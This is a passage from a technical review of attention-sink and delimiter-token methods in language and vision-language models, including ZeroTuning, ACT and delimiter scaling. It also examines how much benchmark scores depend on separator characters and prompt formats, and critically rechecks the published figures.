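Choosing heads accounts for much of the gain in classification. Applying the best single factor to all heads raised the average over the seven datasets from 59.7% to 64.6%, and selecting heads raised it to 71.4%. Selection mattered less on seven multiple-choice datasets, where the average rose from 58.8% to 60.5% with one factor for all heads and to 61.5% with selected heads.

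### Repairing the form of the answer

Many of ZeroTuning's largest gains seem to come from making the model follow the instructions. On SST-2, the unmodified model sometimes answered "neutral", although the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". A larger γ often corrected this. When Han and colleagues inserted 300 irrelevant tokens before the task, the unmodified model's accuracy fell to 32.0%, while ZeroTuning scored 85.4%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so the unmodified model must often have given neither.

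Adding a solved example to the prompt can fix the same problem. With one example, the unmodified model's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 69.6% to 80.4%, close to the 82.4% that ZeroTuning reached without examples. Averaged over four datasets, ZeroTuning gained 6.4 points with no examples, 1.8 with one and 3.1 with two. The results without examples therefore overstate how much ZeroTuning would help a user who already has a good prompt.

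The method also rarely corrects high-confidence errors. On SST-2, it corrected over 80% of the mistakes in which the model had given its answer a probability below 0.5, but almost none of those in which the probability was close to 1. Han and colleagues conclude that the method helps a model use knowledge it already has and does not replace fine-tuning.

### Results on newer models

Han and colleagues also tested ACT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is newer than any model Yu and colleagues used. The average gain was 0.4 points on seven classification datasets and 0.3 on seven multiple-choice datasets. Some classification results changed much more than the average, with accuracy rising from 73.2% to 85.0% on SST-2 and falling from 69.6% to 58.6% on BoolQ.

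This comparison may be unfair to ACT, because Han and colleagues gave each method 500 labelled examples, half the number Yu and colleagues used per dataset. In Yu and colleagues' test, even 600 samples raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.06 points. Still, a method that lowers accuracy by 11 points with 500 labelled examples would be risky to use. Each chosen head should have helped on the held-out questions, so the heads' effects apparently don't always add up.

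ACT is also hard to combine with the software that runs most current models. Su and colleagues note that methods of this type change attention weights after the softmax, but fast attention programs never produce the full table of weights. For this reason, Han and colleagues could test ACT on only one model. ZeroTuning can avoid the problem by multiplying the first token's key by γ. The attention weight then changes exponentially with γ, so accuracy falls sharply if γ is too large or too small.

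Newer tests of ZeroTuning have given mixed results. *BOS Summary* applied a simplified version to six combinations of model and input, with one factor for all heads. Every model also received an instruction to reason step by step. The same paper proposes a different change to the first token, which appears in the last column:

| Model and type of task | Step-by-step prompt only | ZeroTuning, one factor | BOS Summary |
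|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images and text | 72.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images and text | 77.3% | 74.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, images and text | 67.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, images and text | 72.7% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

ZeroTuning improved results in three cases and worsened them in three. The candidate factors included 1, which leaves the model unchanged, so a perfect choice could not have done worse than the prompt alone. The losses must come from random variation or from factors that did well on the 10% of questions used to choose them but badly on the rest. The version tested here also lacks head selection, which makes it weaker than the method Han and colleagues recommend.

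In one layer, the BOS Summary method lets the first token attend to all later tokens while the model processes the prompt. The token's state then varies with the prompt, and later layers usually attend to it less. The size of this reduction does not explain the method's gains. On Llama-3.1-8B, BOS Summary beat the next-best method by 3.6 points, although attention to the first token fell by only 2 percentage points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention fell by 52 percentage points and the gain was 1.4 points.

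*SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) also puts information into the first token. Replacing that token's value vector with an average of the input's features made the model produce meaningless output. Many heads use this token as a sink, and a large value there would dominate their outputs. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images, a gentler version raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 44.1% with a step-by-step prompt to 66.9%. In the *BOS Summary* tests, the same model scored 63.0% with a step-by-step prompt alone and 62.7% with SinkTrack. As with ZeroTuning, most of the gain disappeared when the ordinary prompt worked well.

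In gated models such as Qwen3.5, the first token may receive almost no attention. In that case, a₀ is close to zero and D is close to 1, so moderate values of γ in ZeroTuning have little effect.

### Whether the model loses stored information

ACT takes attention away from full stops, which conflicts with the evidence that they carry summaries. ZeroTuning is compatible with that evidence, because the first token can't hold a summary of later text and full stops receive more attention when γ is below 1.

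ACT identifies sinks by their attention alone, so it can treat an anchor as a sink. Fu and colleagues suggest also checking for a short value vector, since a token with a long one may be passing on information. ACT's choice of heads offers some protection. If a head gets useful information from full stops, reducing its attention to them should lower accuracy on the held-out questions, and ACT would then exclude that head.

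The reduction is also partial. A factor of 0.4 leaves 40% of a head's original attention to the full stop. On MMLU, factors from 0.3 to 0.7 gave nearly the same accuracy, while a factor of 0.1 cut the gain from 0.32 to 0.15 points. The model may need some of that attention, but the difference is too small to be sure.

ACT might help a full stop store information, because it rescales the attention of every token, including the full stop's own. If the full stop attends mostly to itself, as Sun and colleagues argue sinks do, ACT lowers that self-attention and makes the full stop take in more from the words before it. Later tokens would then attend less to the full stop, but its state would contain more information about those words. Yu and colleagues did not separate these two effects, which they could do by calibrating only the later tokens' attention to the full stop.

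The BoolQ results are the best sign that ACT can remove something useful. Lowering attention to the first token by the same factor in all heads raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, while ACT lowered it to 58.6%. Both methods increase attention to words, but they take it from different tokens. BoolQ answers depend on a passage of several sentences, so ACT's drop would make sense if the model used information stored at the full stops. But the two methods also changed different sets of heads, and ACT may have led to more answers in the wrong form. In Yu and colleagues' tests without demonstrations, ACT lowered BoolQ accuracy by only 1.2 points in Llama2-7B-chat and raised it by 0.9 in Llama2-13B-chat.

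Accuracy alone cannot show whether ACT removes surplus attention or discards stored information, because a model can lose some information from full stops and still gain more from attending to words. A more direct test would replace the value vector at a full stop with one from a different sentence, first in the heads that ACT selects and then in those it rejects. If the replacement shifts the answer towards the other sentence only in the rejected heads, ACT is removing surplus attention. If it also does so in the selected heads, ACT is discarding stored information that the model can replace from elsewhere.

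## Strengthening the delimiters between images and documents

ACT moves attention from full stops to words. But when a prompt contains several images, strengthening the tokens that separate them can help. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested answered slightly more questions correctly after this change.

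### How models mix up images

A vision-language model converts each image into a series of tokens and puts them in the prompt with the text. Special tokens mark where each image begins and ends, but models still often confuse the contents of one image with those of another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this cross-image information leakage in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*. In one of their examples, a model had to pick the right caption for a picture of yellow tulips. It chose correctly when the prompt contained only that picture, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" when the prompt also contained a picture of red roses. With another target picture of tulips, the wrong answer included irises or sunflowers, depending on which the second picture showed.

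Processing each image separately would prevent this, but many questions require a comparison. Park and colleagues had models respond to each image separately and then answer from those responses. On MIRB, a set of questions about several images, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 50.5% to 38.2%.

Attention between the images can't explain every such mistake. In an example from Lee and colleagues, only the second picture shows a man on a bicycle, but the model answers that both do. Because attention is causal, the first picture's tokens can't contain information from the second. The confusion must have arisen in the tokens of the question or the answer, which can attend to both pictures.

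### Delimiters as tags

Lee and colleagues compared attention maps with and without the image delimiters. With the delimiters, each image's tokens attended mainly to one another, which appeared as a separate triangular block on the map. The blocks disappeared when the researchers removed the delimiters or replaced them with other special tokens, such as the one that opens a message.

The paper reports a drop of about 10 percentage points, but its own figures show a smaller one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the Mantis benchmark fell from 59.9% to 53.5% when the delimiters were removed and to 53.9% when they were replaced, a loss of about 6 points, or 10% of the original accuracy. Replacing the delimiters kept the number of tokens the same, so a shorter prompt can't explain the loss. But, as with deleted punctuation, the unfamiliar prompt could lower accuracy by itself.

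Lee and colleagues interpret each delimiter as a tag for its image. Global sinks attract attention from the whole prompt, whereas an image delimiter attracts it mostly from the tokens of one image. The output of a head at token q then has two parts:

```
o_q = Σ p_qd v_d  +  Σ p_qj v_j
      delimiters     all other tokens
```

Here p is an attention weight and v a value vector. If every token in the second image gives that image's delimiter a weight of 0.3, and the delimiter's value vector is (2, 0), each token receives (0.6, 0) from it. This shared vector could help later layers group the tokens together. In one measurement, the third delimiter added about 15 times as much to the third image's tokens as the second delimiter did, and 30 times as much as the first.

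The image's tokens can attend only to a delimiter that comes before the image, so a tag of this kind cannot summarise the image. The end marker could, but only for later tokens.

The tag account also requires the delimiters of different images to have different value vectors. Every image in Qwen2.5-VL begins with the same special token, and the model uses position only in queries and keys, so these tokens have identical value vectors in the first layer. The vectors can differ in later layers, after each token has attended to different earlier text. Lee and colleagues measured how much each delimiter contributed, but not whether the vectors pointed in different directions, so they did not test this requirement.

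### Scaling the hidden state

The method multiplies the hidden state h of each delimiter by a factor λ above 1 in a few layers, and leaves all other tokens alone:

```
h* = λh
```

Strengthening the delimiters needs no training, takes no extra time or memory, and works with fast attention implementations. When Lee and colleagues changed the attention weights directly instead, even the 3-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on MIRB with 140 GB available.

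A larger state gives the delimiter a larger key, which multiplies its attention scores by λ. Suppose a token in the second image can attend to four tokens, and λ is 1.5:

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiter of image 1 | −1 | 0.028 | −1.5 | 0.009 |
| Token in image 1 | 1 | 0.206 | 1 | 0.106 |
| Delimiter of image 2 | 2 | 0.560 | 3 | 0.780 |
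| Token in image 2 | 1 | 0.206 | 1 | 0.106 |

Attention to the token in the other image falls by about half. The delimiter's value vector also becomes 1.5 times as long, so its contribution roughly doubles, from 0.56 to 1.17 times the original vector.

But attention to the other token in the same image falls by the same proportion, because softmax divides both weights by the same total. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, Lee and colleagues found that attention from the third image to the first two fell by about 50%, while attention within the third image hardly changed. Softmax can't produce this difference in a single layer, unless the within-image measurement includes attention to the delimiter itself. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger tag. Longer value vectors don't affect the weights in their own layer, but they change the states from which later layers compute queries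 and keys. Tokens with the same tag might then match each other better, provided the tags differ between images.

### Before or after normalisation

The method works as described only if the scaling comes after the normalisation step at the start of each attention block. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this type of normalisation gives the same output when its input is rescaled. With the learned weights set to 1:

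```
RMSNorm(h) = h / √(average of hₖ²)

(3, 4)    →  (0.85, 1.13)
(4.5, 6)  →  (0.85, 1.13)
```

If the model normalised the state after the scaling, the delimiter's query, key and value in that layer would not change. The residual stream would still hold the enlarged state, so anything later layers added would be smaller relative to it. That might change the model's behaviour, but not by the mechanism in the table.

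The formula in the paper includes no normalisation. The appendix describes the scaled state as going through the projections to queries, keys and values, so that all three grow. This implies that the scaling comes after normalisation, although the paper never says so directly. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues scaled each of the three after its projection, where the normalisation at the start of the block can't cancel the change. These are the Mantis scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

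| Scaled at the delimiters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9% |
| Queries | 61.8% |
| Keys | 62.7% |
| Values | 61.3% |
| All three | 63.1% |

All the published Mantis scores are consistent with a test of 217 questions, so each question counts for 0.46 points. The gains in this table therefore amount to between three and seven questions, too few to rank the three parts. The gain from queries is also hard to explain with the tag account, because a delimiter's query affects only what the delimiter takes in, not how much other tokens attend to it.

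### Which tokens and which layers

Other tests on the same model and benchmark suggest that the choice of token matters:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| Scale the delimiters in layers 0–3 | 63.1% |
| Scale them in layers 10–13 | 59.9% |
| Scale them in layers 22–25 | 54.8% |
| Scale them in layers 32–35 | 59.5% |
| Scale the first token of the prompt instead | 60.4% |
| Replace the delimiters and scale the replacements | 53.0% |
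| Give each image its own position in time, without scaling | 62.2% |

Scaling the first token, a global sink, led to one more correct answer. Scaling the replacement tokens didn't recover any of the accuracy lost by replacing the delimiters, so scaling apparently works only on tokens that the model learned to treat as image boundaries.

The last row uses a video feature of Qwen models that gives each frame its own time position. It produced only two fewer correct answers than scaling. This supports the idea that the model needs a clearer signal of which image a token belongs to, whether or not that signal comes from a delimiter.

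### Uneven gains

Lee and colleagues tested nine models on four benchmarks. The table shows the change in points:

| Model | Mantis | MuirBench | MIRB | QBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.22 | +5.11 | +0.93 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.46 | +2.92 | −0.52 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +1.85 | +0.70 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| InternVL3-1B | +2.77 | +0.76 | +1.76 | −0.60 |
| InternVL3-2B | +2.31 | −0.04 | +2.58 | +0.40 |
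| InternVL3-8B | +1.84 | +0.04 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.92 | +0.16 | +1.14 | +0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | +0.92 | +0.27 | +0.51 | +0.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.85 | +0.31 | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The largest gain was on MuirBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 37.31% to 42.42%. Of the 36 scores, 11 rose by more than a point, 22 rose by less and 3 fell. The average gain was about one point. Many of these differences could individually be due to chance, but 33 increases out of 36 would be unlikely if scaling had no effect. That count is weaker evidence, though, because Lee and colleagues tuned each model's scaling factor on 10% of the test questions.

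The gains are also small compared with the effect of the test set-up. Park and colleagues reported 30.4% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MuirBench, 7 points below the baseline score here. For the 7B model, the two papers' scores differ by 15 points. Park and colleagues warn that such scores are sensitive to the instructions and generation settings.

### The route through the question

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen et al., 2026) independently tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test added one to five irrelevant images to questions about a single image, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly for every rotation of the answer options. Scaling the delimiters by 8 in layers 0 to 3 raised average accuracy from 59.3% to 61.0%. The effect varied between benchmarks, from a gain of 9.4 points on questions about the sizes of objects (CLEVR) to a loss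 of 3.8 on counting (MIMIC). Fine-tuning on prompts with irrelevant images worked much better, reaching 66.6%, or 69.6% with an extra penalty for changing the answer when such images were present.

Their other experiments suggest why the gain was modest. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with one image but incorrectly with five irrelevant ones added, and blocked different attention links in layers 9 to 17:

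| Blocked link | Failures repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| From the text after the images to the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

Most of the repairable interference therefore seems to reach the answer through the text rather than through other images. The second row probably understates the importance of links between images, because that block also cuts every image off from the first token, which is an attention sink.

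Delimiter scaling mainly reduces attention between images. Lee and colleagues found that it reduced attention from text to images by only 10%, which they present as an advantage because the model needs that attention to answer. However, scaling therefore leaves mostly intact the route that mattered most in Huynh and colleagues' tests. Stronger delimiters might still help the question's tokens select the right image, but neither study tested this.

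### Tables and documents

Lee and colleagues also scaled the separators in text-only prompts. On TQABench, which asks questions about several tables, accuracy rose from 37.38% to 37.84% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 37.50% to 38.14% for Qwen2.5-7B. They point out that the smaller model with scaling beat the larger one without it, but the two models were only 0.12 points apart without scaling.

The effect on summaries of several news articles was smaller still. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100:

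| Model | MultiNews | WCEP-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.16 to 37.24 | 27.30 to 27.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.18 to 37.19 | 29.74 to 29.77 |
| Phi-1.5 | 26.30 to 26.36 | 9.57 to 9.80 |

For these text tasks, they chose the settings on the test set. Trying several scaling factors and keeping the best will usually produce a small gain even if scaling has no real effect, so these results are very weak evidence that the method works on text.

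Strengthening the delimiters may help less on MultiNews than it does with images. MultiNews separates its articles with five vertical bars, and a language model has probably been trained far less on that mark as a document boundary than a vision-language model has on its image delimiters. Mixing the articles' contents also does less harm than mixing images does when a question is about only one of them, because a summary has to combine the articles.

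### Why the opposite change can help with full stops

A model can't identify which picture shows a bicycle unless it tracks which tokens belong to which picture, so weakening the boundary between pictures should lower accuracy. On Mantis, a factor below 1 did lower Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy, and attention between the images persisted. By contrast, in many of the questions used to test ACT, the answer depends on the words and hardly at all on where a sentence ends, so a head that attends heavily to a full stop has less attention left for those words.

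Lee and colleagues gained accuracy by strengthening delimiters in the first four layers, whereas ACT leaves the first two layers alone and weakens full stops in later ones. Strengthening image delimiters in layers 22 to 25 lowered accuracy by 5 points, so extra attention to a delimiter may help while the model is grouping tokens but hurt once it has to use their content. Yu and colleagues did not try strengthening full stops in the early layers, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two results comes from the type of token and how much from the depth.

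## Changing one character between examples

Lee and colleagues strengthened delimiters inside the model. Anyone who writes a few-shot prompt can also change them from outside, by typing a different character between the demonstrations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that this choice alone moved five models' scores on MMLU by 16 to 46 points. (This team, from Meta and New York University, is not the one behind the survey of attention sinks.)

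They used 30 separators in turn: the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With "#", the film prompt would read:

```
Review: A joyful film. Sentiment: positive#Review: Dull and slow. Sentiment: negative#Review: I loved it. Sentiment:
```

The demonstrations and questions stayed the same. The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst score across the 30 versions.

### Scores with 30 separators

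Besides MMLU, the tests included commonsense-QA, which has five options per question, and ARC-challenge, a set of school science questions. All the models were instruction-tuned.

| Model | Worst on MMLU | Best on MMLU | MMLU spread | Commonsense-QA spread | ARC-challenge spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (newline) | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% ) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
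| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 45.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

These are the published figures, but Qwen's MMLU spread should be 25.0. In the paper's full results, its lowest score is 40.1%, with "$".

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of the 30 scores, so one unusually good or bad character can account for most of it. GPT-4o's spread falls from 45.6 points to 29.7 if we exclude "?", and to 17.6 if we also exclude ":". It scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters. Gemma's spread on commonsense-QA falls from 16.4 points to 2.4 if we exclude "?". On ARC-challenge, Gemma scored 69.7% with a newline and between 59% and 62% with every other character.

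For Llama-3.1-70B on commonsense-QA, by contrast, leaving out the worst character reduces the spread only from 40.0 to 38.8 points, because the scores are scattered over the whole range. The larger Llama model was therefore no more robust than the smaller one, at least on this benchmark.

The small spreads on ARC-challenge are probably related to what the model must produce. In the standard version of the evaluation software that Su and colleagues used, the model compares the full texts of the possible answers on ARC-challenge, but only the answer letters on MMLU and commonsense-QA. In those two tests, the separator comes directly after a letter, so the prompt can accidentally contain strings such as "A+" or "C#" that have their own meanings.

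The prompts may also have been unusual apart from the separator. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% on MMLU with its best separator character, whereas Han and colleagues measured 67.4% for the same model with no demonstrations. The published settings remove the space that normally comes between "Answer:" and the letter, which may partly explain the lower score. Su and colleagues say they wanted a consistent procedure rather than the highest scores, which is reasonable, but a model might tolerate an odd separator better in a more familiar prompt.

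They also report that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their scores support this only when the models get different characters. When the three smaller models all get the same character, Qwen comes first on MMLU with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma with 5 and Llama with none. Llama can lead if, for example, it gets a newline while Qwen gets "#" and Gemma gets "?". Still, a leaderboard is not very reliable if a semicolon can make Qwen and Gemma trade places.

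The choice of separator still matters when the prompt contains more demonstrations. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to sort into 77 classes, Su and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "class_00", so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could be as low as 20% or as high as 80%, depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations. Large gaps remained as the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten.

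### The lookup test

Su and colleagues studied why separators matter using a task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator between the pairs.

They then compared a newline with a space, using a method called feature ablation. It replaces one token in the prompt and measures how much the output changes:

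```
score of a token = output with the token − output with the token replaced
```

Suppose the model gives the right value a probability of 0.90 when newlines separate the pairs, and replacing the correct key lowers it to 0.10. The key's score is the drop, 0.80. If the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.06 with spaces, the score is 0.64. The score with newlines is then 25% higher, which is the average difference Su and colleagues found. The difference was far too consistent across prompts to be chance.

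This score measures how much the output depends on the key by any route, including routes through several layers and feed-forward networks. The researchers call it an attention score and conclude that a good separator steers attention towards the right key, but the calculation doesn't use attention weights.

The higher score could also result from the model's success rather than cause it. If the model gives the right value a probability of only 0.05, replacing the key can lower that probability by at most 0.05. A separator that makes the model fail for any reason will therefore tend to reduce the key's score.

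The test also doesn't show that the newline carries information about the pair before it, because Su and colleagues replaced keys, not newlines. A newline might only mark where one pair ends and the next begins, much as an image delimiter may help a model keep two pictures apart. Comparing newlines with spaces is harder because Llama's tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it, so a prompt with spaces may have no separator token.

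Activation patching could test for storage directly, using a newline's state from a prompt with a different pair before it.

### Naming the separator

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which separator to expect. Su and colleagues added a line saying that the prompt contains questions with answers, separated by the character in question. They left out Gemma, which doesn't accept the kind of instruction they used. These are the results on the two benchmarks with the large spreads, including the corrected value for Qwen:

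| Benchmark and model | Average before | Average after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Commonsense-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Commonsense-QA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Commonsense-QA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

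The MMLU row of the paper's table has two mistakes. It swaps the labels for the prompts with and without the extra line, and it swaps the gains of two models. Qwen's gain is 14.2 points, as the paper's text says, and Llama-3.1-8B's is 2.8 points.

Naming the separator mainly makes models more accurate, though Su and colleagues say it makes them more robust. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including those with ARC-challenge, but the spread across separators shrank in only five. Llama-3.1-8B became much more accurate on commonsense-QA but also much more sensitive to the separator.

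The largest gains may not come from naming the separator either. On MMLU, the original prompt already introduced the questions, so the new line added little except the separator. On commonsense-QA and ARC-challenge, the original prompt had no introduction, so the new line also introduced the questions and answers. A control prompt with only that introduction would show how much of the 28-point gain it explains.

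Su and colleagues recommend a newline or "!" for users who don't want to name the separator. That is good advice for the open models they tested, but not for GPT-4o. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 61.0% with "!", its third-worst character, and 67.1% with a newline, slightly below its average of 69.3%. A newline may work well in open models because it is so common in their training text, though this doesn't explain why "!" also works well. In one instruction-tuning dataset, newlines made up 67% of the delimiters counted.

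They also tried to remove this sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instructions, with random characters replacing the newline in the chat format. They report no consistent improvement over the same model fine-tuned in the usual way, and suspect that the training data was unsuitable because it contained no few-shot prompts.

Llama-3.2-3B had little sensitivity left to reduce. After the usual fine-tuning, its MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across the 30 characters. With random characters in training, they ranged from 54.3% to 56.5%. Even the lowest of these scores is higher than the best score of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Either Llama-3.2-3B was never very sensitive to the choice of character, or the usual fine-tuning had already removed most of its sensitivity. The second possibility would be an important result, but the paper doesn't give the model's scores before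 fine-tuning.

### Earlier tests of whole formats

Su and colleagues' result fits an older, broader finding about prompt formats. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied spacing, capital letters, the numbering of options and the separators within each demonstration, while keeping the wording, the choice of demonstrations and their order fixed.

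In one task, the model sorts short passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when spaces replaced the colons. Guessing would give about 25% if the four types were equally common, so the model with the colons must have strongly favoured the wrong labels.

Large differences between formats are rare. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, although the largest was 76, in LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

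In LLaMA-2-7B, changing the separator between a field name and its text clearly changed accuracy in 43% of tasks, or 22% by a stricter test. For capitalization, the figures were 3% and 0%. When Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were random. Improving a format one change at a time is therefore unlikely to lead to the best one.

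Testing hundreds of formats on a full dataset is expensive, so they built a tool called FormatSpread that concentrates on the extremes. It treats each format as a slot machine with an unknown rate of success θ:

```
θᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ + right answers so far, βᵢ + wrong answers so far)
```

In each round, FormatSpread draws a random θ for every format, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions and updates its counts. Promising formats get more tests, but formats with few tests are still chosen sometimes because their draws vary more. FormatSpread uses half its test budget to search for the best format this way and the other half to search for the worst. With 51,200 test answers for 320 formats, its estimate of the spread was within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the tests equally among the formats gave an estimate within 4 points.

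Trying more formats can widen a spread but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Their median spread of 7.5 points, from 10 formats, is therefore not directly comparable with Su and colleagues' figures from 30 separators.

The number of formats matters even more for the main contrary result. In *PROMPTPRISM*, Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four delimiters between the parts of a prompt: a blank line, a line of hash signs, a tab and a long space. They found no statistically significant effect in Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.2 3B. But they used only ten examples from one writing task, with 50 runs, and all four delimiters are common ways to divide a text, unlike an ampersand between two exam questions.

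Their experiment could detect large effects, since moving the question to the middle of the prompt cut Claude's score on the same task from 56.5 to 13.5. The delimiter result is therefore good evidence that ordinary delimiters don't cause a drop that large on this task, but it can't rule out a difference of a few points.

### Right answers that score as wrong

Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. A researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, or let the model write freely and use a rule to extract the answer. Either method can fail when a new format changes how the model phrases its answer. Sclar and colleagues found that a single small change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the output had to begin with the expected answer, and in 11% when they compared probabilities instead.

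Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gives a clear case. One of the prompts in this study tells the model to return its answer as a JSON object, a simple data format, and nothing else. Suppose the right option is B:

| Output | Answer that the program finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `{"answer": "B"}` | B | Right |
| A line of three backticks, then `{"answer": "B"}` | None | Wrong |

The backticks are a code fence, which programmers use to set off code from other text. A person would see the same answer in both rows, but a program that accepts only JSON stops at the first backtick. Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs for this prompt with a code fence. The program could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta doesn't show what followed the fences, so some of the fenced answers may also have been wrong, or cut short by the 24-token limit.

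The study used five prompts on seven question-answering benchmarks. For each model, this table gives the average gap between the best and worst prompt:

| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, accuracy and the share of readable outputs had a correlation of 0.825. Part of this correlation arises because an unreadable output always counts as wrong. After allowing for differences between models, benchmarks and prompts, Mehta found that each 10-point fall in readable outputs went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy, which is roughly what we would expect if most of the unreadable answers were right.

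The prompts differed in what they asked the model to write, which is a much larger change than a new separator. Qwen-2.5-72B was barely affected, which shows that it follows output instructions well, but it might still be affected by a "$" between demonstrations.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that marking explains most of the sensitivity to prompts. They gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts for each of six benchmarks. They marked the answers in the usual ways and then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under the usual marking, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They also report a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation. It may be a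 misprint for 1.7.)

Simple scoring rules can also penalise right answers to open questions. One common measure compares the words in two answers, so "50 years" gets half marks against "fifty years" because only one of the two words matches. On mathematics problems, where the marking program could recognise equivalent expressions, scores were already stable without a judge.

People who checked some of the answers agreed closely with the judge. Their marks also show that the wording of a prompt affected many individual answers, but the average stayed stable because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

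It is unclear how much of this applies to separators, because Hua and colleagues didn't vary them. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues extracted the answer from the model's text with a rule that accepts a letter only if, apart from a closing bracket, it is followed by a full stop, a space or the end of the output. The rule would miss a right answer if GPT-4o copied the separator and wrote "B?" or "B:", which could explain why "?" and ":" were its two worst characters. But the rule would also miss "B#", and GPT-4o scored 77.6% with "#". The explanation therefore works only if GPT-4o copied some characters and not others, which one could check by reading its outputs.

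For the open models, Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so every question got a valid answer and unreadable text can't explain the spread. But Hua and colleagues consider this method unreliable, and Gemma's range of 25% to 90% came from it. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is" may give all four letters tiny probabilities, and the most likely letter may not match the answer it would have written. Having the models write out their answers to the same 30 prompts, and having a judge grade those answers, would show how much of the spread is real.

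### Models released in 2026

Studies of newer models have varied layout, order or the whole prompt, but not the character between demonstrations alone. The closest experiment comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*. They changed separators in few-shot prompts for Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, on five classification datasets. They also measured how many predictions changed when they sorted the demonstrations by class instead of shuffling them:

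| Change to the prompt | Accuracy (points) | Predictions changed by sorting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space instead of a colon and space | −5.5 | +11.2 |
| Tab instead of a colon and space | −4.4 | +15.6 |
| Space instead of a newline between fields | −7.9 | +15.6 |
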